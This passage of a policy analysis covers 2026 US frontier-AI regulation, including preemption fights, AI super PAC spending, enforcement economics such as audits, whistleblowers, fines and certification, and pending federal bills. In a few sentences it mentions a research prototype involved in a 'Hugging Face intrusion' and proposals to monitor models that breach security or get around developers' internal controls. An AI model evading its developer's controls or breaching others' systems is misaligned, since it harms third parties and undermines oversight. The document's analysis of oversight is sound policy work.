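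According to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), the June draft would have required audits of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI twice a year in return for the three-year freeze. That is more often than Illinois requires. But 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the freeze, warning that the industry would use the freeze in court to strike down state measures. Keith reported that Fiefia, who signed the letter, later said that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

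The FRONTIER Act's original text would have blocked new state duties on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the core of the California, New York and Illinois laws. On 19 November its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, instead proposed "floor preemption", under which federal law would set a minimum, overriding weaker state laws but leaving stricter ones in force. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, had not agreed to the changes by the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

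Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but a bill still needs 60 votes in the Senate, where they hold 56 seats. They will need four Republicans as well as the president's signature.

### One national standard

Frontier models reach users in every state, and a catastrophe would not be confined to one of them. The federal government also has classified intelligence and national laboratories, which state attorneys general lack. Even Fiefia, a defender of state laws, told Keith's panel that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A single standard would also spare companies from proving the same thing to several authorities.

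Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, argues that inconsistent laws burden small businesses most and may drive some services out of a state. He gives the example of online safety, where some laws require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal data they could use to do so, which makes it hard to satisfy both requirements.

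The frontier laws do not yet conflict in this way. Their thresholds match, and a developer that meets the reporting deadline in New York and Illinois also meets California's longer one. Industry groups cite figures that cover a much wider range of AI legislation. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, but most had nothing to do with training frontier models. Its economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, an estimate that depends on the group's own assumptions.

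Companies can want both uniform rules and lighter ones, but the savings from each can be calculated separately. Suppose a developer spends $30 million a year on the duties in the strictest state and another $6 million because other states' paperwork differs. A national standard as strict as that state's would save it $6 million. A freeze on state laws with no federal duties would save it $36 million, $30 million of it from escaping the duties. A company that wanted only uniformity would accept the strictest state's rules nationwide.

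Trahan's floor would protect strict state laws, but each state could still add its own duties, and the differences would be a real burden on developers. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, told the same panel that Congress could avoid much of this burden by matching the strongest state protections, because states would then have less reason to add more.

The level of government also affects how easily a company can stop a bill. To block a federal bill, an opponent needs to win over just one of the House, the Senate and the president. Moving the decision to Washington before a federal law exists therefore gives developers a good chance of facing no binding rule at all.

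### AI money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs fought over these questions in the midterm elections. A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future favours light federal regulation, and Public First favours stricter rules. Most figures in the table come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*:

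| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Notable backers | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| New York's 12th district | $8 million against Alex Bores | $15 million for Alex Bores |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

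Brockman's donations came from his own money, not OpenAI's. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic, as a company, has given millions of dollars to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that the money not go to elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts total giving by AI developers and their leading figures, to super PACs and such nonprofits, at more than $180 million by September. That exceeds the networks' combined spending partly because Leading the Future kept much of its money in reserve.

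Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, lost the Democratic primary in June. Sledge calculated from federal filings that the two networks spent $21.3 million on his race, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries. The strategy copies Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry uses to reward friendly candidates and punish critics. It can work even when the money doesn't decide the race, because other lawmakers who see what happened to Bores may hesitate to write a similar bill.

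In this case the warning may have backfired. OpenAI employees protested, and Brockman cancelled a second donation of $25 million. Only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Sledge's sources attribute this to AI's growing unpopularity. Leading the Future gave more than $2 million in support to Byron Donalds's campaign for governor of Florida, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that its donors oppose. Wiener won a seat in the House with Public First's help.

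The win rates do not measure influence, because Leading the Future supported many candidates in safe seats, who would have won anyway. A better measure would be how the winners vote on preemption, but they don't take office until January.

Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, and that a watchdog alleges this broke federal disclosure rules. If the allegation is true, this would be evasion, but no authority has ruled on it.

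### Safety work as an argument against regulation

Some critics think that developers use safety research to hold off regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) builds on the legal scholar Tim Wu's distinction between two ways to reduce the burden of a law, "avoidance" and "change". Avoidance means arranging a technology so that the law does not apply. For example, encryption and synthetic data may help a company argue that it is not handling personal information. Change means influencing what the law will require. Yew and Judge place open models, safety evaluations and alignment techniques (which train a model to behave as intended) in this second group.

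Yew and Judge's best example is the argument that the science of risk evaluation is too young. In 2023 OpenAI urged governments to help mature the "nascent" practice of evaluating risk. In his 2024 letter on SB 1047, Amodei called the same immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Yew and Judge argue that developers treat their evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary safety frameworks but too immature to support binding law, so more research strengthens the voluntary system and postpones the legal one.

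The two positions can be consistent. A company can overrule a test that gives a silly result, while a court applying a rigid statute may have to punish someone over that result. The Carnegie Endowment's defence of SB 53 also starts from how little officials know. But a developer that makes this argument in good faith should be able to say what evidence would make the science mature enough, since otherwise it could make the same argument indefinitely.

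Yew and Judge's argument concerns the effect of safety work on regulation, so it is hard to test against Carpenter and Moss's demand for evidence of intent. They do not claim that safety techniques fail or that the people who work on them are insincere. The evidence on open models is better. Google asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the AI Act because of its importance to innovation, and the final act contains an exemption. Many researchers and small companies also wanted one, so the outcome can't be credited to Google alone.

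California's legislature made companies' voluntary commitments enforceable in SB 53, which is a counterexample to the simplest version of the theory, that such commitments work mainly to prevent laws. The office of Senator Scott Wiener described the bill as turning companies' own commitments into law to create a level playing field. Still, a law based on the industry's documents tends to contain what the industry has already offered. SB 53 requires published frameworks, which leading developers already had, but omits SB 1047's liability provisions and its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down.

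### OpenAI, Anthropic and the rival explanations

The opposite charge is that large developers want regulation because it burdens their competitors, as Stigler's airlines did. A third possibility is that a developer would accept costly precautions if its rivals had to take them too. The three explanations predict different behaviour:

| Explanation | What the developer should support | What it should oppose |
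|---|---|---|
| It uses safety work to resist regulation | Voluntary standards and more research | Binding duties |
| It wants to burden rivals | Duties that it can meet more cheaply than they can | Exemptions for smaller companies |
| It wants rivals bound as well | Costly duties for every important competitor, with outside checks | Gaps that let a competitor escape |

OpenAI's record before 2026 fits the first row best. It opposed SB 1047, and in an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) warned against a "patchwork" of state rules and asked California to align its rules with national and international standards. OpenAI clearly preferred lighter state rules, but Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* points out that the letter did not mention SB 53 by name, so OpenAI's later support for that bill was a change of emphasis, not the withdrawal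 of formal opposition.

On 21 August 2026, a month after disclosing its role in the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Under its proposal, developers would have to monitor models in training or evaluation for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal controls. The first explanation does not predict that a developer would ask for binding duties.

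An expert who spoke to Fortune (2026) saw mixed motives behind OpenAI's request, including a possible "regulatory moat" against competitors. The request would do little to keep out small companies, because lawmakers had raised SB 53's revenue threshold, exempting more of them from most of its duties. It would mainly affect Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which could all afford to comply. It could still help OpenAI compete with any of them that monitors its training less closely than OpenAI does.

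That also fits the third explanation, since slowing down would put OpenAI at less of a disadvantage if its rivals took similar precautions. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. But OpenAI had not said whether it would monitor models during training if California rejected the idea, and a company that wanted the precaution for its own sake could have promised to do so either way.

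The request was also narrow. In June OpenAI had proposed mandatory federal evaluations of the most capable models but argued that regulators should not decide whether a company may release them, according to CSO Online's *OpenAI responds to White House executive order on AI governance* (2026). After a scandal, a company may ask for a modest rule to head off a stricter one. In September OpenAI endorsed four California bills, some of which it had previously declined to support. Newsom signed two of them, on independent evaluation and audits, the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI gave up very little by endorsing those two so late.

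Anthropic endorsed SB 53 only days before it passed. Trade groups that count Amazon, Google and Meta among their members opposed the bill, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that large companies as a group wanted it as a barrier to competitors. Meta itself was less critical, and its spokesman told TechCrunch that the bill was a step towards balanced regulation (*Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*).

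Anthropic already had a safety framework, so the law cost it less than it would cost a company starting from nothing. If compliance added $2 million a year to Anthropic's costs and $20 million to a careless rival's, Anthropic would gain from the law whether it cared about safety or only about competition. Its endorsement therefore doesn't show which motive it had. Neither motive fits very well with its part in the SB 1047 amendments, because a company that wanted its rivals firmly bound had little reason to limit the attorney general's power to sue them.

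A company's support for a duty would be much stronger evidence if the company didn't already meet that duty and would find it expensive to do so. California's legislators may soon provide such a test. The state's November recommendations on incident reporting and outside testing go well beyond OpenAI's August request, and would also make regulation expensive for Anthropic to support.

### Making influence visible

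US governments cannot simply ban lobbying, because the Constitution protects the right to petition them. Since the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* decision, the Constitution has also protected unlimited independent spending on elections. Campaign Legal Center wants to overturn that framework, and in the meantime proposes stronger donor disclosure and stricter enforcement of the rule that super PACs act independently of candidates. Donor disclosure would help voters see who paid for a campaign, but it would not reveal who asked a legislator to remove a provision from a bill.

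A legislature could fix that more easily by publishing the text of every amendment that a company or campaign group requests, along with who requested it and the reason they gave. The European Parliament already requires members who steer a bill to list the organisations that gave them input. If California had kept such a record, anyone could look up who wanted the audits removed from SB 53 and judge their reasons. Companies might respond by making their requests in conversation, so legislators would have to be responsible for recording them.

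## Inspection, penalties, whistleblowers and rewards for compliance

Once a law has passed and covers a developer, its effect depends on enforcement. Under the deterrence condition, k < p(F + L), a developer moved only by cost complies when compliance costs less than the average penalty for a breach. Each enforcement tool works mainly on one of these terms:

| Tool | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Inspections, audits and registration | Raise the detection probability, p |
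| Whistleblower protection and payments | Raise p |
| Fines | Set F |
| Liability | Raises the developer's other losses, L |
| Power to stop a release | Raises L and can remove the gain from a breach |
| Legal protection for certified firms | Lowers the net cost of compliance, k |

### What repeated audits can find

An auditor rarely has time to check everything. Suppose a developer has N controls, such as limits on who can copy model weights, and the auditor checks s of them at random. If the auditor notices a fault in a checked control with probability d, one audit catches any given fault with probability

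p = (s/N) × d.

For the auditor in the earlier example, who checks 8 of 20 controls and notices 80% of the faults in them, p is 0.32. The probability that n independent audits catch the fault is

1 − (1 − sd/N)^n.

For three audits this is 1 − 0.68³ = 0.686. The auditor can improve on these figures in several ways, and can also do worse:

| Design of the audit | One audit | Three audits |
|---|---|---|
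| 8 random controls, 80% of faults noticed | 32% | 69% |
| 8 random controls, every fault noticed | 40% | 78% |
| 16 random controls, 80% noticed | 64% | 95% |
| 8 targeted controls, 80% noticed | 64% | 85% |
| The same 8 controls every time, 80% noticed | 32% | 40% |

The targeted audit is designed for a case in which five of the 20 controls account for 75% of all faults. The auditor checks those five every time, along with three of the other 15 at random. One such audit is as good as a random audit of twice as many controls, but over three audits the targeted approach does worse than the random one because the auditor seldom checks the other 15. A developer that knew the auditor's priorities could also hide a breach among those 15, where a single audit would have only a 16% chance of finding it. The auditor should therefore keep the priorities secret and continue to check some controls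 at random.

Better-targeted audits can deter breaches with smaller fines. If a breach saves a developer $200 million and the fine is the only consequence of being caught, one random audit deters it only if the fine exceeds $625 million. With one targeted audit, a fine of $313 million is enough. The EU's maximum fine for a developer with a turnover of $20 billion is $600 million, which would be enough with the targeted audit but not with the random one.

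The auditor's access affects d. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, proposes counting the hours that experts spend testing a model and weighting them by the testers' independence and access. An hour with full access to the model's internals has a weight of 1, and an hour with only the public interface has a weight of 0.2. A thousand hours of testing through the public interface would therefore count the same as 200 hours by equally independent testers with full access. Mehta chose these weights for illustration and has not calibrated them.

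### Registration of frontier models

Auditors can't examine a model they don't know exists. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) points out that American authorities keep registers of cars, pesticides and medical devices but have none specifically for AI models. New York's new register will list large developers but not their models.

Hadfield's proposal, first made with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly in 2023, would require a developer to register its most advanced models with a national registry before deploying them in the country. The developer would disclose how much computation and data it used for each model, where the data came from, how many parameters the model has, which tests it ran, and what it knows about the model's capabilities and risks. Only the government would see the filing. The developer would not have to meet any safety standard or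 run any particular test, but it would face penalties for an incomplete or fraudulent filing.

Commercial buyers would also have to check that a model has a valid registration, much as employers must check that a new employee may legally work in the country. This gives the developer's customers a reason to help enforce the rule and extends it to foreign developers that want to sell in the country. The government could also suspend a model's registration, which would force buyers to stop using it. A 30-day suspension of all its models would cost the developer with a $20 billion turnover about $1.6 billion in sales, more than twice the EU's maximum fine.

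Buyers would need a way to check a registration continually, perhaps each time their software calls the model. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* already advises businesses to review their contracts with AI developers for new safety duties and to consider how to suspend autonomous functions when necessary.

Registration works less well for models that nobody buys. The duty to register would begin when a developer wanted to deploy a model, so it probably would not have covered the research prototype behind the Hugging Face intrusion. Lawmakers could extend registration to internal models, but there would be no customers to check whether those models were registered. A developer could also run very few tests and list them honestly, but the registry's staff would notice the short list and could compare it with other developers' lists.

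### "Trust but verify" in November 2026

Someone still has to check whether a developer's filings are true. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* set out the principle of "trust but verify" in June 2025, but SB 53 relied more on trusting developers than on verifying their claims. Two reports in November 2026 were attempts to correct this.

In a Carnegie Endowment report published on 10 November, Ziosi and colleagues focus on how to implement the existing law. Officials must decide which companies it covers, how detailed a safety framework has to be, and how to sort incident reports. These decisions can change how likely breaches are to be detected, without a new statute. Outsiders can recognise a breach of a detailed promise more easily than of a vague one, but detail also gives developers more reason to promise less.

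Sorting reports is a form of targeting. Suppose a state receives 400 incident reports a year, 20 of them serious, and its staff can investigate 50. If they chose at random, they would investigate two or three of the serious cases. A quick first reading that raised this to 16 would require few extra staff.

California's own report, published on 16 November, proposes letting the state order the shutdown of a model in an emergency and putting every major developer under continuing oversight by independent evaluators, in addition to the testing and reporting duties already described. The state could also cap the computing power a company uses to have AI systems do AI research, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. Continuing oversight would address the weakness that the air pollution studies found in scheduled checks, because a developer could not limit its care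 to the week of an inspection.

Wiblin supports the plan and says California can act sooner than Congress. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through, and Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in each house of the legislature.

### Whistleblowers

Employees may know about a breach that an auditor would never think to look for. Suppose n employees know about it and each independently has a chance x of reporting it. The authority then learns of it with probability 1 − (1 − x)^n:

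| Chance that each employee reports | 5 employees feel able to report | 20 employees feel able to report |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10% | 33% |
| 5% | 23% | 64% |

In practice the employees' decisions are not independent, because each may wait for someone else to speak. The table still shows why it matters whom a law protects. If 20 people know about a breach but only five have legal protection, the other 15 may never report it.

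SB 53's special whistleblower protection covers only employees who work on critical safety risks. It excludes contractors and engineers on other teams who discover a problem by chance. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. SB 1047 would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on critical risks.

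The gap is smaller than it seems for employees, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law to a government agency. SB 53's narrower definition matters most when an employee outside the safety teams sees a serious danger that breaks no law.

The law also limits whom an employee can safely tell, because it does not mention outside evaluators. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October said the company had fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests" of the business. OpenAI gave a different reason. Whoever is right, a law that relies on evaluators should specify what employees may tell them. The June forerunner of the federal FRONTIER Act would ban retaliation against whistleblowers (DLA Piper, *Unpacking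 the Great American AI Act*, 2026), but Congress has not passed it.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, covering contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026, but it does not offer them financial rewards. In November 2025 the EU's AI Office opened an online tool through which people with a professional connection to a model provider can report suspected breaches anonymously, in any official EU language.

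The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers. Since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, whistleblowers whose original information leads to sanctions of more than $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected. In the year to September 2024, the SEC paid $255 million to 47 people.

Research suggests that paying whistleblowers helps expose and deter fraud. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies. Employees exposed 41% of the cases in healthcare, where informants can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. Healthcare differs in other ways, so payment may not explain the whole gap. Berger and Lee (2022), in *Did the Dodd-Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?*, estimated that the SEC's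 whistleblower programme reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22% at the companies it affected most. That estimate is uncertain because researchers cannot observe undetected fraud.

An AI whistleblower programme like the SEC's, which pays informants 10% to 30% of the money collected, would need large fines to fund it. California's maximum fine of $1 million would give an informant between $100,000 and $300,000, which might not persuade an employee with shares worth several million. A $600 million fine would give them between $60 million and $180 million. Informants paid by percentage may also let a breach grow before reporting it, which could be disastrous with a dangerous model. The SEC can reduce an award if the informant delayed unreasonably, and an AI programme could do the same.

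Paying whistleblowers also attracts useless tips. The SEC received almost 25,000 tips in the year to September 2024, and two people sent more than 14,000 of them. An AI regulator with a few dozen staff would need a quick way to discard useless tips.

### Fines, liability and stop orders

A fixed fine is simple, but it doesn't grow with the company. A fine tied to turnover does, but it can be trivial for a new developer that has raised billions and sold almost nothing. A fine of 3 per cent on turnover of $10 million is only $300,000. The AI Act avoids this problem by setting the maximum at 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

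Lawmakers can also make a fine grow with the length of the breach. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)). If a developer saved $200 million by ignoring the law, its fines would cancel out that saving after 100 days at the lower rate, or ten days at the higher one. Because the fine keeps growing, the developer has a reason to stop even after an authority has caught it.

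But the bill's coverage is narrow. It applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train. If a company offers a system to others, the system must also have earned the company at least $500 million the year before. Read literally, this revenue requirement would exclude a new model in its first year. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would not have covered the Hugging Face intrusion, which prompted public concern two days before the bill was introduced.

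Liability depends on the harm victims can prove and applies even when a regulator has overlooked a danger, but courts usually act only after the harm has occurred. The federal legislation Dario Amodei proposed on 30 November 2026 would combine liability with testing. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a company that met the new safety requirements could still be sued for harm it caused.

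Suppose a developer could save $200 million by releasing a model before finishing its safety tests. A fine deters this only if it outweighs the saving. If an authority can instead block the release until the tests are complete, the developer gains nothing by skipping them, though the authority still needs to know whether the tests were good enough.

Stopping the release of a safe model is also an expensive mistake. If an authority wrongly held back one safe model in ten for 60 days, and each would have earned $5 million a day, developers would lose an average of $30 million across all safe models. Users would also lose the benefits of the delayed models. Officials who fear causing such losses may hesitate to stop a release, so the threat of doing so may deter developers less than it appears to.

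The power to shut down a model is easier to use if regulators can also take smaller steps. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill following OpenAI*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes a graduated scheme in which regulators could throttle a model's capabilities, limit access to it, suspend it or shut it down completely. A regulator with weak evidence could begin by limiting access while it investigated. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records of its activity.

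Companies disagree with safety advocates about the details. In October, *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated among lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release. Amodei's proposals six weeks later included letting the government block models that fail safety tests, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Some campaigners and progressive lawmakers thought even this was too weak.

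### Certification in exchange for legal protection

Rewards can make compliance attractive where penalties are weak. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by private bodies, which the government would authorise and supervise. These bodies would certify developers that met a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from tort lawsuits, in which victims seek compensation, over customers' misuse of their models, but could still face civil rights and consumer protection claims.

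Under Ball's scheme, several private certifiers would compete, using different technical standards and methods of checking. He argues that a central government regulator would adapt too slowly. The scheme applies to a whole company, as in entity-based regulation, so certifiers could inspect internal models and security practices.

A developer would join a voluntary certification scheme if it expected to save more on lawsuits than it would spend on certification. Suppose certification costs $50 million a year. A developer that expects to pay $80 million a year in lawsuits over misuse saves $30 million by joining, while one that expects to pay $30 million stays out. The second developer may expect to pay less because its models are safer, or because victims would find it harder to trace harm to them. A voluntary scheme could therefore miss a developer because courts are unlikely to hold it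 responsible.

Protecting certified developers from lawsuits can also remove a useful incentive to install safeguards. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would prevent misuse that would otherwise cost the developer $60 million in compensation. An uncertified developer would install it to save $40 million. A certified developer would not face the lawsuits, so it would install the safeguard only if the certifier required it or it had another reason to. The protection is worthwhile if the certifier catches more problems than the courts would have punished, but harmful if certification is a formality.

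Lawmakers could limit the danger by shielding a certified developer from liability only up to a fixed amount, or by withdrawing the shield if the developer misled the certifier. Developers would still have some reason to prevent harms the certifier missed. Amodei's approach avoids this problem by leaving liability in place, but gives developers less reason to accept oversight voluntarily.

### Licensed private regulators

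Other proposals would make private oversight compulsory. In 2023, Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, suggested "regulatory markets". As Mehta summarises the idea, governments would set the outcomes they wanted and license private regulators, which would compete to oversee developers. The government would audit the private regulators. Competition could produce cheaper and better testing methods, and a private regulator could pay salaries that a government agency can't.

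Competition between regulators could also reward leniency. Suppose a strict regulator charges a developer $5 million and requires safeguards costing $200 million, while a lenient one charges $15 million and requires safeguards costing $120 million. The developer saves $70 million by choosing the lenient regulator, even though its fee is three times as high.

Car testing provides evidence of this effect. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 private testing stations. Stations with more local competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed. A common national standard, with the same test everywhere, did not prevent this leniency.

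A government can deter private regulators from leniency by threatening to revoke their licences. Suppose a regulator expects to earn $150 million over five years if it is honest, or $200 million if it attracts another client by being lenient. If the government would take away the licence and all these earnings on discovering the leniency, the regulator can expect to earn more by being honest when the chance of discovery exceeds 25%. To discover leniency, the government still needs people who can judge a safety test, but they would have only a few private regulators to watch. The government could remove most of the temptation by assigning developers to regulators, as the Gujarat experiment did with auditors.

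A single private regulator would also stop developers from choosing the most lenient of several. In July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a watchdog modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), according to a Bloomberg report cited in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). FINRA is a private body that supervises American stockbrokers under the SEC's oversight. Nearly every broker that deals with the public must join it, so brokers can't switch to a more lenient regulator. But its members also fund it, and a similar AI body would have only a handful of members, any of which might provide a large share of its budget.

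### The MONITOR, SAFE AI and FRONTIER bills

By early December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system of evaluations and give the government power to block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. They differ mainly in who tests and what a model must satisfy, as Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, explain:

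| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act, as revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent verification organisations |
| Main requirement | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal or external use | No binding federal safety standards |
| Sponsors | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Representative Lori Trahan |
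| Position in early December 2026 | Introduced on 3 December | Discussion draft | Revised outline published on 19 November |

The MONITOR Act relies most on the power to stop a release. A developer would need a licence for each advanced model, so releasing one without approval would itself be a breach. Schiff announced the bill as part of a wider AI safety package, according to Targeted News Service.

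The SAFE AI Act uses the widest range of tools. Its evaluators would raise the probability of detection, its standards would limit what developers could choose, and developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. It would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

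The bill's weakness is that most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed into law in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost at once. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, presents the bill as bipartisan, and Maloy is its only Republican sponsor.

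The FRONTIER Act concentrates on detection. Its July version would require any developer above the states' compute threshold to publish transparency reports and report incidents, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. It used California's thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage (Rep. Trahan's office, *The Frontier Act* (2026)). A Commerce Department official would license outside assessors. The department could suspend development if it found an "imminent catastrophic risk", and developers that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)).

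Without binding federal standards, the assessors would judge a developer largely against its own plans. The rules could then adapt as models change, but the developer would still have an incentive to promise less. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Jay Obernolte, who has not joined the revised version, had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December.

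Bills that have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Even with their new majorities, Democrats will find it hard to pass legislation because the process is slow and President Trump resists measures that could hinder the industry, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump has encouraged "self-policing", but Hashim and colleagues report that his administration has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, although the September accord is voluntary.

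### Staff, capture, delays and relocation

A regulator with strong inspection powers needs enough staff to use them. Suppose five developers each make ten important changes a month to their internal models, and testing each change takes four evaluators two weeks. The 600 tests a year would occupy about 100 full-time evaluators, nearly three times the size of the EU's enforcement unit. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay would give the government time to recruit them, but it would compete with AI companies for the same people.

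Federal agencies also lack some of the authority they need. Mehta notes that neither CAISI nor the Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, can require companies to report AI incidents. In 2025 the government shifted CAISI's focus towards standards and innovation. Officials who receive reports may still be slow to act, as Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors were. Mehta proposes that expert groups agree on their responses in advance, so that a report of stolen model weights, for example, would immediately lead to restrictions.

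Evaluators who work inside a company may become sympathetic to it and report fewer of the dangers they notice. Suppose visiting evaluators notice 40% of dangers and report 90% of those, so that 36% are reported. If embedded evaluators notice 80% because they have more access, they do better as long as they report more than 45% of what they notice. The extra access can therefore make up for a modest loss of independence, but not a severe one. Fixed terms, like those of resident inspectors at nuclear plants, would limit this risk.

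There are so few experts that it is difficult to keep regulators and developers strictly separate. Ziosi and colleagues disclose that, of the people who worked on the Carnegie Endowment's November report, one has since joined Anthropic, one has joined OpenAI and another now works at the California office that receives incident reports. These moves do not show that anyone's advice was biased. A long ban on moving between regulators and developers would reduce conflicts of interest, but it would also deter people from working for the regulator. A shorter ban covering only companies an official had personally assessed would deter fewer people.

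The effect of a required delay depends on which activity it postpones. Amodei proposes that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future ones. This would slow research, but the developer could still sell the model in the meantime. InfoCom reports that Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait and has postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The much shorter voluntary wait fits the earlier argument that a precaution puts a company at a greater disadvantage when its rivals don't have to take it. For tests before release, drug regulation suggests that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to save time than imposing tight deadlines.

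Developers could threaten to leave a strict state or country. Wiblin argues that they could not move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state can, within limits, regulate companies that do business there wherever they are based. A developer that earned $1 billion a year from Californian customers would lose more by leaving the market than by paying $200 million to comply. Developers could still open new laboratories elsewhere over several years, and the state might not notice until it had lost much of its influence over the industry.

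Foreign rivals pose a harder problem, because a developer that sells nothing in the United States can ignore a US registry. Trump has cited the risk that China will catch up as a reason for lighter rules. Amodei wants tighter controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, which he says would let American companies be more careful. If the controls kept Chinese developers a year behind, a three-month wait would use up a quarter of that lead.
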